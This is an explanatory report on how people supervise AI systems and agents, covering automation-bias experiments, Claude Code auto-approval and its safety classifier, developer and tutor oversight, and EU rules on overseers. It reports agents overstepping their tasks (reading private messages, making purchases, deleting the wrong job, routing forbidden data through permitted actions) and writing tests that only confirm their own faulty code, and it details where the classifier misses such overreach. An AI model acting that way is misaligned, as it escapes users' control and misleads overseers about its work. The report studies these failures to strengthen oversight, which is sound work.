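Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with AI help. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work or if they had a more favorable view of AI.

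#### Explanations and better displays

Explanations help if they make checking easier. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarizes five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking an answer took less effort than solving the problem. An explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied how people check the work of an agent that uses a web browser. In an early test, the agent logged that it had added three items to a food order. One participant believed the log, but the basket contained only two. The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With this display, twelve participants found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were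 more confident that the agent was right.

Changing what the reviewer sees had a larger effect in an experiment by Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice data into a file and later asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know what is in the file. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 such requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays:

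| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

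More information accounts for most of the improvement. The benefit of reorganizing it is less certain because the margin of error includes zero. Even with the best display, reviewers let through about a quarter of the unsafe requests and took twice as long as with a short description. They would probably do worse in ordinary work, where far fewer than half of all requests are unsafe.

#### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

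"Cognitive forcing functions" are designs that interrupt automatic acceptance, for example by making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), such designs have reduced overreliance, but people often found the most effective ones frustrating or cumbersome. But *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people assessing the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three such designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations.

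Reviewers who already have their own answer can still miss most errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who had formed their own ratings of teaching videos checked AI ratings that included planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors (55% of the largest and 29% of the smallest) and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They seldom revised their own ratings, whether the AI was right or wrong, so a prior opinion may protect people from bad advice but also keep them from using good advice.

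If the refund clerk had to judge every claim first, the shop would lose much of the software's benefit. It could instead ask her to do this for a random sample, which would also keep her in practice.

#### Rules written in advance

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether writing rules in advance avoids the problem of attention. In the study, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

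Participants who reviewed every action themselves blocked 60% of this overreach. In another group, a model allowed routine actions and referred the rest to the participants. It referred all seven overreaching actions, but participants approved 46% of them. A third group set rules to allow, forbid or ask about each type of action, and blocked only 40% of the overreach. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about.

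These participants could write the rule themselves, and they mostly chose to postpone the decision until each case came up. Few wrote firm rules, so the result doesn't show that firm rules fail. Some approvals may also have been reasonable, since people can welcome help they didn't request. At least 84% of each group, for example, approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Yan also added participants to the rules group after random assignment had ended, which weakens the comparison.

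Another recent experiment, *Comparing human oversight strategies for computer-use agents*, had a similar result. According to *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), the oversight strategy affected how often people encountered problematic actions more than how well they corrected them. A design that keeps dangerous requests from reaching people may therefore help more than one that tries to improve their judgment.

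#### Planted test cases

Airports have long used planted cases to keep screeners alert. Software inserts images of guns or explosives into X-ray pictures of real bags, and the screener then learns that the threat was fictional. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that this makes threats less rare and gives screeners feedback they would otherwise rarely get. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* refers to a "probe benefit" for finding rare targets, and tests whether it depends on feedback and extends to targets that look unlike the planted ones.

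The evidence from AI-assisted work is more indirect. In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) planted wrong suggestions in a coding tool used by 55 students. Students who more often accepted suggestions with a single keystroke were much more likely to accept the wrong ones. The researchers measured students' attention but didn't try to improve it. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants saw their results after three tasks, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose afterward from 28% to 51%. One participant said that failing a task had made them suspect a trap. But participants also had more practice by then, so feedback may not explain the whole improvement.

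An organization can also use planted cases to estimate how many real errors its reviewers miss. Suppose the refund clerk corrects 60 of the software's real mistakes in a month and catches 12 of 20 planted ones. She caught 60% of the planted mistakes, so the shop can estimate that the software made about 100 real mistakes and that she missed about 40. If the planted mistakes are easier to spot than the real ones, the shop will underestimate how many she misses.

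### Careers, colleagues, retaliation and skill

Most of these experiments tested people on an unfamiliar system in a single session. Participants in Yan's study took about 11 minutes on average, and those in the study by Hossain and colleagues took about 20. At work, an employee who keeps holding up a release might get a poor performance review, while one who approves a disastrous release might lose her job. These pressures push in opposite directions, so employees could be more or less vigilant than volunteers.

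The participants also had no coworkers to consult, whereas the child welfare screeners needed a supervisor's approval for some overrides. Colleagues can point out an error that one person missed, but they can also teach a newcomer that approving without checking is normal.

Retaliation is harder to reproduce in a laboratory, because researchers cannot ethically threaten people's livelihoods to see whether they stay silent. Experiments can therefore show whether people notice a fault, but not whether they would report it to a manager who wants to keep the system running.

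A single session is also too short for people to lose much skill. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed regular AI users before their experiment, and one said, "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI." Vaccaro and colleagues say their estimates do not establish how working with AI affects skill retention. An employer could plant comparable errors every few months to test Bainbridge's prediction about people who only monitor.

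## How people supervise AI agents at work

Unlike the experiments, usage records from Claude Code, the programming agent in the 1,053-tester study, cover months of work on people's own projects. The records show when people step in and how that changes as they get used to the agent. They can't show how many problems people missed, because nobody planted errors in that work.

### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

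At the start of 2026, manual approval was the default in Claude Code, but users could turn on full auto-approval to let the agent work without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 used it in more than 40%.

Users can also interrupt the agent while it is working. Anthropic measured the share of turns that users interrupted. A turn begins when the agent starts work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9%.

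Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users supervise differently. New users check each action in advance, so they have little need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. On this reading, people have shifted their attention to the moments where it is most useful. But many of them may instead have stopped paying attention, and interruptions may have risen for other reasons.

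Both measures of supervision are incomplete. The auto-approval rate shows how often people give up the chance to check an action beforehand, but they may still watch what happens next. The interruption rate doesn't include the times someone should have stepped in but didn't, and many of the interruptions it counts aren't corrections. When Anthropic sorted 500,000 interruptions by cause, 32% supplied missing technical information or corrected the agent, 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% happened because the user had enough help to carry on alone.

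The average interruption rate rises with experience from 5% to 9% of turns, and part of this rise may come from greater use of auto-approval. A user who approves actions one by one can stop a bad one by refusing it, but with auto-approval on, she has to interrupt. For greater use of auto-approval to explain the whole rise, users at every level of experience would have to interrupt about 21% of turns with it on and 1% with it off. If the real gap is smaller, experienced users did become readier to interrupt, though Anthropic notes that they may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

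The experienced users may have differed from the newer ones from the start. Anthropic included only users who signed up after September 19, 2025, and published the results five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have already trusted the agent when they signed up, and people who disliked it may have stopped using it.

In records from agents that other companies run on Anthropic's models through its API, a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, so people seem to check the smallest share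 of actions on the tasks where an agent has the most opportunities to go wrong.

Anthropic concluded that regulators should ask whether people can monitor agents and intervene, instead of requiring human approval for every action. The company sells these agents and benefits when they run for longer. But the academics Baum and Laux also argue that a required approval doesn't amount to oversight.

### Approved commands and rejected plans

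Anthropic reported that users were approving 97% of permission prompts by August 2026. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which Anthropic published before it changed the default, put the figure at 93%. But users rejected 39% of plans, in which the agent sets out what it intends to do before it starts. Anthropic takes this contrast as a sign that people approve prompts by reflex and read plans more carefully.

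The percentages alone don't prove that users are inattentive to prompts. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them, and a plan contains many more things to object to than a single prompt does. Suppose a user objects to 3% of individual steps and rejects any plan containing at least one such step. If objectionable steps occur independently, she will reject about 39% of 16-step plans without being any stricter about plans than about prompts. Users may also send back a plan simply to ask for a change. The tester experiment is better evidence of inattention to prompts, because the commands in it were dangerous and most people approved them.

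People can judge a plan against what they want done, which they understand well. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and used a model to work out who had made each meaningful decision. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

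This division of labor suits people who know the subject. When users showed expertise in the task, the agent took about 12 actions per instruction, compared with five for novices. Hard evidence, such as passing tests, confirmed success in 28% to 33% of sessions rated intermediate or above, compared with 15% of novice sessions. Long stretches of unsupervised work therefore don't necessarily indicate carelessness. But the model inferred expertise partly from whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user, so the rating may reflect how well a session was going.

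Users also can't prevent some serious mistakes by controlling an agent's plan. In an example Anthropic adapted from its incident log, a user told an agent to cancel "my job", meaning a task running on shared computers. The agent looked through the running jobs, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. A plan to "cancel the job" would have looked fine, so the user could have caught the mistake only by noticing which job the agent had chosen.

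### Handing approvals to a classifier

Many users had stopped reviewing individual commands before Anthropic changed the default. As of June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks turned off.

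*Auto mode for Claude Code* describes Anthropic's alternative to approving each action, which the company first offered as a research preview. On August 14, 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans. On October 22, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would make the same change on those plans a week later. Individual programmers had already been giving up single approvals by changing their own settings, but the new default meant that people in other kinds of work would also give them up unless they chose otherwise.

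In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can read files and edit those in the current project without a check. Most riskier actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's reasons, because Anthropic did not want the agent to persuade it to make a bad decision. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

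In Baum and Laux's terms, the classifier has therefore replaced the user as the gate, while the user keeps the switch. When Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4%. It missed about nine (17%) of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the shared record of earlier changes. Only the user knows for certain what she meant. A permission prompt lets her say so, but it helps only if she reads it.

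Anthropic acknowledged this tradeoff when it introduced auto mode, calling it a substantial improvement for people who had been skipping permission checks but "arguably a regression" for anyone who approved every action carefully. The company then made auto mode the default for both groups.

By then it had some evidence from real use. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. But users chose their own mode, and flagged sessions are not typical, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. The software developer Simon Willison accepted the case for the change because people tire of confirming actions, but he pointed out that the classifier still misses some dangerous commands.

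The change also affects who has authority over the rules. Anthropic wrote more than twenty default rules about what to block. Users can add their own rules and exceptions, and an administrator can impose a setting on the whole organization or turn auto mode off. A programmer who gives up authority over individual cases can therefore gain some authority over the rules, if she edits the settings and her employer lets her.

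### The decisions that stayed with people

Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, describes how engineers at three companies use the new system. Anthropic published these accounts to promote auto mode, so they show which arrangements are possible and not how common they are. Together with Anthropic's own description, they suggest that people still handle five kinds of decision:

- Users can ask for a plan and reject it before the agent starts.
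- They deal with exceptions. The classifier hands control back after repeated blocks, and it is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company. A user who wants one of these has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.
- They review finished code. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three proposed code changes waiting after it stopped at 5 a.m.
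- Some still check high-stakes changes step by step, as Anthropic recommends. Chad Kunsman, who works on cloud systems at the software company Gusto, leaves auto mode when an agent is working on live infrastructure.
- Some keep control of what the agent tells other people. Evan Magnussen, an engineering manager at Garner Health, set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages.

A person's time is better spent on the last two cases, where an error is expensive or hard to undo. Kunsman's reason was that "you're still responsible for what happens."

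Zhou can in principle stop his agent at any moment, but he is presumably asleep for much of the night. So his influence over the agent's seven hours of work depends on how well he sets up the task in the evening and how carefully he reads the result in the morning.

### How developers check an agent's work

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about overseeing AI agents in July and August 2025. They found four forms of oversight work and ordered them by when they happen. This order partly reflects the interview questions, since the researchers asked what people did before, during and after an agent's run.

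The first form, "a priori control", means setting limits before giving the agent a task. One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete, while another had barely changed the default settings. In "co-planning", the developer and the agent work out an approach together. Developers broke large tasks into small pieces they could test separately, and sometimes wrote the crucial lines themselves to show the agent what they wanted. "Real-time monitoring" means watching the agent work, and "post hoc review" means checking what it produced.

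The developers rarely watched an agent in real time. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a run that took unusually long. Anthropic similarly attributed some interruptions to slowness. When the developers caught a mistake midway, correcting the agent often failed. One developer had to stop the agent, rewrite the instructions and start again.

This counts against Anthropic's suggestion that experienced users actively monitor their agents, though not decisively, because the developers mostly gave their agents small tasks that left little to watch, and they spoke several months before Anthropic's study. The developers had shifted their attention to the plan and the finished code. Whether this was more useful than watching the agents work depends on how they reviewed the code, and they relied on shortcuts.

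If the plan looked right, several developers assumed that the agent had followed it, although some also complained that agents ignored instructions or forgot earlier decisions. Others skimmed the code or the agent's summary for anything that looked odd. When the work was unfamiliar, some simply trusted the agent. One developer who had known the programming language Go for a month released a feature written in it and said of the code, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit."

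Passing tests doesn't prove that code is correct, but treating it as proof was perhaps the most tempting shortcut. Test results are much quicker to read than code, but they are only as good as the tests, and the same agent often writes both the code and the tests. Suppose the refund shop's agent mistakes kettles for gift cards. It writes code that refuses refunds for kettles and a test that checks for the refusal. The code passes, and a developer who reads only the results sees nothing wrong. The code would have failed a test written by someone who knew the shop's policy.

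One developer drew that conclusion and said that people must take full responsibility for the test cases, even if they never look at the code. People would then exercise their authority by setting rules rather than deciding case by case, since one test applies to every later version of the code. This approach would not catch silent defects like those in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues.

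Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. A developer who asks an agent to fix one problem has to review the code again, because the agent may have changed something else. Few people can do that all day for a large volume of code they didn't write. The developers also put in more effort when the stakes were higher. One let agents "run wild" on prototypes, while another approved every line of serious software because colleagues would rely on that developer's knowledge of the code to make decisions.

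The interviews record what developers said they did, but don't show what errors they caught. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and most had generous budgets for using agents. Developers under more pressure may take more shortcuts, and less experienced ones may not recognize them as shortcuts.

### Tutors who doubted that their reviews mattered

People outside software may find it harder to see what their supervision achieves. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-month study of eight tutors on a university statistics course. The course gave its 159 students a chat assistant to help with exercises. Besides teaching and grading, each tutor had to read at least five anonymized conversations a week and write feedback on how the assistant should have behaved.

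The oversight was asynchronous, because the student had usually moved on by the time a tutor read the conversation. It was also selective, since eight tutors working at the minimum rate would produce 480 reviews in twelve weeks, while the students had 2,493 interactions with the assistant.

After six weeks, the tutors described the work as repetitive and tiring. Seven of the eight were unsure what effect their feedback had. Nobody had yet used it to change the assistant, because the lecturer wanted to check the quality of the feedback before letting it affect students.

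In the ninth week, the researchers introduced six changes. Tutors could now filter conversations, save them for later, share them with one another, receive comments on their feedback and send messages to students. The researchers also used the tutors' feedback, for the only time, to revise the assistant's standing instructions, telling it to keep its explanations short and give away less of the answer in its hints.

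Most tutors liked choosing which conversations to read, and sharing odd or funny ones gave them a sense of community. In the questionnaires, seven of the eight reported a greater sense of mastery than before. But in the final workshop, all eight still questioned whether their interventions mattered. One asked whether anyone would use the reviews to improve the assistant.

The tutors also lacked a shared standard. One realized that they had called something a problem in one conversation and seen it the opposite way in another. Two sensible tutors can also disagree about whether a hint gives away too much or too little, and the assistant cannot follow both. Faas and colleagues argue that no interface can settle this. Someone responsible for the course has to decide how the assistant should behave.

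They also argue that the tutors' doubts about their impact reflect a problem with the oversight itself. A better screen can show a tutor what her feedback did only if it had an effect. A more cheerful screen that hid the lack of effect might have improved the questionnaire results without giving the tutors any more influence.

The study covered only eight tutors and about three weeks of the new interface, so it cannot show how most overseers would react. It also measured how the tutors experienced the work, not whether they spotted the assistant's mistakes. Still, it is one of the few studies to follow people who supervised an AI system as an ordinary part of their job.

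### Why developers have more influence than tutors

The developers and the tutors all reviewed an AI system's work after the fact, but the developers could do much more about the mistakes they found. A developer can fix the code before anyone uses it, and can also add a line to the agent's instructions and see within minutes whether the change worked. If the agent keeps failing, the developer can write the code by hand. The tutors reviewed conversations that had already happened, and could influence the rule only through the lecturer and the researchers, who acted on their feedback once. They could not stop students from using the assistant.

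A developer's freedom to drop the tool has limits too. One person Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed used an agent that another team had set up, and didn't think their own team could choose its model. Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. An organization can put developers in the same kind of position as the tutors by choosing the agent, fixing the settings and asking developers only for comments.

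Software development is also easier to supervise than other work. Anthropic says that people can test code, compare versions and review changes before release, whereas in other fields checking an answer may take as much expertise as producing it. A tutor, for example, cannot run a test to find out whether a hint revealed too much.

Most of what is known about supervising agents comes from software engineering. It made up nearly half of agents' actions on Anthropic's API, while customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each accounted for no more than a few percent. Work such as processing refunds barely appears in the data, which come from a single vendor.

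Workers outside software can have even less authority than the tutors, who could at least record that the assistant was wrong. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 people in healthcare, finance and management who used AI systems at work, mostly prediction and scheduling tools rather than agents that run commands. Physicians still made the final decision, but bank employees had to explain to customers why software had approved or refused their loans. Lee and colleagues use the term "accountability-authority asymmetry" for situations in which workers answer for outcomes they no longer control.

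### The growing work of managing agents

Even people with real influence over their agents have limited time to use it. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Employees responded by taking on "meta-work", which includes monitoring groups of agents and building tools to see what they are doing.

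Meta-work grew from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive Claude sessions, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (2026). Meta-work includes building tools as well as watching agents, and the percentages are shares of sessions rather than of working time, so they don't measure how much time employees spend on oversight. If employees also ran more sessions, the number of meta-work sessions grew faster than their share.

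The growth fits Gray and Suri's prediction that automation keeps producing new human tasks. A product design team at Anthropic used to write short text for the company's website. When AI took over that writing in the spring of 2026, the team moved to writing prompts and tests for Claude. Everyone kept their jobs, which is easier to arrange at a company that is growing quickly and trying to reassign staff.

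Junior employees' share of Anthropic's technical departments fell from 21% in early 2025 to 14%, and their share of technical hires fell from 27% to 9%. Hiring managers put more weight on judgment and independence, so the new work of managing agents seems to go mainly to people who already have experience. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) found a similar pattern in 66 interviews about 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and said that the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganizing jobs around it. Because all of these companies were Anthropic's customers, the interviews provide little evidence about firms that tried agents and gave up on them.

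None of these figures measures how many hours people spend checking agents' work. The closest is an estimate by Wilmers and colleagues that even nontechnical employees would need half their working week just to read everything their agents write. Checking it would take longer, so they must leave much of it unread or unverified. Researchers could measure this better by asking workers at many companies, using different vendors' products, to keep a diary of the time they spend reading, testing and correcting agents' work.

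Waiting for a person also took up 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions at Anthropic, and the company describes human attention as the bottleneck. The software engineer Lorin Hochstein notes in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (2026) that the report doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Some of the waiting is time that a person needs to read. If managers treat the waiting as waste, the easiest way for employees to reduce it is to approve work faster, which would move what Aghion and Tirole call real authority to the agent.

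## Legal powers and job protection for overseers

When an employer treats time spent waiting for approval as waste, careful review can hurt the reviewer's career. A law could limit that pressure by giving reviewers the right to disagree with the software and protecting their jobs when they do. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to appoint people who can overrule certain AI systems. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which covers app-based work such as food delivery, also protects such people from dismissal.

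Neither law would help the refund clerk. The AI Act's oversight rules apply only to "high-risk" systems, meaning safety-related AI in regulated products and AI for a list of sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. Refunds are not on the list. But if the shop used AI to rank job applicants, the rules would apply to the recruiter who checked the rankings.

### Overseers under the AI Act

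The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system, from the deployer, which uses it. The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out what the provider must make possible. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee the system must be able to:

- understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
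- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

These requirements apply to the product. A hiring tool could meet the last two by letting the recruiter reject a ranking on the screen and giving her a working stop button, even if her manager forbade her to use either.

*Article 26*, on the European Commission's website, requires a deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and to give them the necessary support. It doesn't define authority, and it leaves the deployer free to organize its own staff and resources. A company could plausibly argue that the recruiter has enough authority even if she needs her supervisor's consent to reject a ranking and only the head of department can stop the tool.

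The two articles therefore deal with authority over individual cases and stopping the system, but give the overseer no say over the system's rules. She may have some indirect influence, because a deployer with reason to think that a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend it and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. If a recruiter reports in writing that the tool rejects everyone who has taken maternity leave, her employer can hardly claim later that it had no reason to act. But the duty to suspend belongs to the company, and Article 26 doesn't protect the employee who wrote the report. Another article extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act, but it is less clear how that would help a recruiter whose manager simply thinks she overrides too many rankings.

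The Act is strictest about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people with the necessary authority have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. For other systems, the Act does not require an overseer to approve the output before it takes effect.

Requiring awareness of automation bias is a weak remedy. In the European Commission's experiment with recruiters and bankers, a warning about discrimination did not stop participants from passing on the AI's bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. A recruiter's caseload and deadlines, for example, are set by the deployer, and no provider can build them into a product. Levitina (2024), in *Humans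 in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, objects more broadly that EU law does too little about the quality of oversight and the overseer's place in an organization's governance. Green's objection that oversight mandates assume people can do the job also applies here.

### Postponed rules and exempt systems

The EU had planned to apply these rules from August 2, 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect six days earlier and postponed them. Articles 14 and 26 now apply from December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers explained that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The regulation did not change the wording of either article.

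Some systems will be exempt for longer. If a vendor sells a system before the relevant date, the rules apply to it only after a significant change to its design, and the exemption also covers later copies of the same model. A company could therefore buy a hiring tool in 2029 and have no duties to its overseers under Article 26, if the vendor had sold the first copy by December 1, 2027 and not significantly changed the design since. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even without such a change.

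The amendments also weakened a duty that already applied, which was to ensure that staff who work with AI were sufficiently literate in it. Companies must now only "take measures to support" that literacy, and don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Another change may help overseers. The Commission must publish guidelines on applying Article 26, and could use them to specify what authority an overseer needs.

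### The Platform Work Directive's protection from dismissal

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), covers companies that organize work through an app or website and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. If a delivery company's software recommends closing a courier's account because his deliveries have slowed, Article 10 requires a human to make the decision.

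The company must also employ enough people to oversee the effects of its automated decisions. These overseers must have the authority to do their job, including the authority to override automated decisions. The company may not dismiss them, discipline them or treat them badly for doing it.

Overseers' findings can also affect the rule. At least every two years, the company must evaluate how its automated decisions affect workers, and it must involve the workers' representatives. If an overseer finds that the software has violated couriers' rights or poses a high risk of discrimination, the company must take steps to prevent such decisions in the future, including, where appropriate, changing the system or no longer using it. The overseer can't order the change herself.

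| | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Platform Work Directive, Article 10 |
|---|---|---|
| One case | The system must allow overrides, and the overseer must have the "necessary" authority. | The overseer must have authority to override. |
| The rule behind many cases | The overseer has no stated role. | Certain findings oblige the company to act, if necessary by changing the system. |
| Stopping the system | The system must have a safe way to stop, and the company must suspend it if it appears to present a risk. | Certain findings may oblige the company to stop using the system. |
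| The overseer's job | These articles do not protect it. | The company may not punish her for doing it. |

An overseer may still find her protection hard to enforce. When a company dismisses a courier for using his rights under the directive, he can demand written reasons. If he presents facts that suggest retaliation, the company generally has to prove that it had another reason. The article that shifts the burden of proof covers people who perform platform work and doesn't mention overseers. Unless national law helps her, an overseer may have to prove retaliation herself, while her employer holds most of the evidence.

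She also has no guarantee that the job will last. The directive forbids the company from punishing her for overriding the software, but the company could still make her redundant when the software improves, as long as it kept enough people for effective oversight.

### Four countries on time

A directive takes effect through national laws, and an employee usually can't enforce the directive itself against a private company. EU governments had until December 2, 2026 to pass the necessary laws. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, found that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so. About half of the other 24 countries were debating legislation, and eight, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft.

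In the end, four countries met the deadline, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026). The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which is listed with the other three in the keywords of *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). Some of the remaining countries may follow soon. The Czech government has published a draft law and expects its main provisions to apply from January 1, 2027, according to *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* (Szabová, 2026). France's labor minister had already said the country would be late.

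In 23 of the 27 member states, people who oversee platforms' algorithms can't yet rely on the directive's protection, though ordinary employment law may protect them. It is also too early to know whether overseers with this protection override more bad decisions. Because countries are adopting the directive at different times, researchers could test this by comparing the same company's overseers in countries with and without the new law.

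### How courts and regulators recognize nominal review

A company can give an overseer full formal authority and still expect her to approve everything. Courts and regulators have encountered this problem under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions that software makes alone if they seriously affect a person. A company might try to avoid the restriction by having an employee sign each decision.

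The EU Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms and argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The judges also worried that customers would otherwise be left unprotected, since SCHUFA could deny having decided anything and the bank couldn't explain the score.

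The ruling gives more weight to who actually made the decision than to the bank's formal right to make it. The court asked how much the score influenced the decision, not how carefully anyone had considered it, so the ruling doesn't establish that bank employees were careless. A careful loan officer would also follow an accurate score most of the time.

British law deals more directly with the reviewer's role. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if it was made without "meaningful human involvement". The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, has advised that a reviewer must do more than routinely apply the software's recommendation. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to go against it, and must weigh it together with other relevant information. If reviewers routinely agree with the software and can't show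 that they genuinely assessed its output, the regulator may regard the decisions as solely automated.

That test works better for the careful loan officer, because a bank can defend a high rate of agreement by showing that she opened the files and considered other evidence. Cigna's batch-signed denials would probably fail it. But proof of assessment usually means paperwork, and reviewers can learn to paste the same text into every case. The law firm DLA Piper recommends recording overrides and using patterns of disagreement to update the model or its rules, which would at least give reviewers some benefit from the extra work.

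The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) is similarly skeptical of nominal review. EDPS (2025) defines human oversight as active involvement that includes the ability to intervene. It also questions the assumption that having a human supervise a decision is enough to make the decision non-automated and, separately, the assumption that operators have the authority to decide.

In 2023, an Amsterdam appeal court found that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic part in deactivating several drivers accused of fraud. Simet and Bacciarelli report that Dutch regulators fined the company €825 million in August 2026 for firing drivers through automated systems. Such a fine gives employers a good reason to want careful reviewers. But the rights enforced in these cases belong to the drivers, and a reviewer whose manager tells her to hurry up can't invoke them on her own behalf.

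### Workers who may stop the line

Some factories gave ordinary workers the authority to stop the production line long before anyone proposed a stop button for AI. A worker on a Toyota assembly line who notices a problem pulls a cord, and a team leader comes to help. The line stops only if they can't solve the problem before the car reaches the end of the work station, so a mistaken pull causes very little disruption.

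Workers' use of such a cord depends a great deal on their managers. BBC News reported in 2007 that workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky pulled the cord 2,000 times a week, while those at a new Ford truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan pulled theirs twice. The BBC attributed the difference to generations of mistrust between Ford's workers and managers. The plants differed in other ways, and a pull may not have meant the same thing in both, but Ford's workers are unlikely to have had a thousand times fewer problems to report.

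A plant in Fremont, California is a better comparison, because many of the same people worked there under two systems. General Motors closed it in 1982 after years of poor quality and bad labor relations. Two years later it reopened as a joint venture run by Toyota, which rehired much of the old workforce. John Shook, who worked for Toyota on the project, recalled in *How to Change a Culture* (2010) that a GM manager was surprised to hear that workers would have the right to stop the line. Toyota replied that they would have an obligation to stop it. The plant's quality soon improved dramatically, but Toyota had also changed the training, the teams and much else, so the new rule about stopping the line can't explain all of the improvement.

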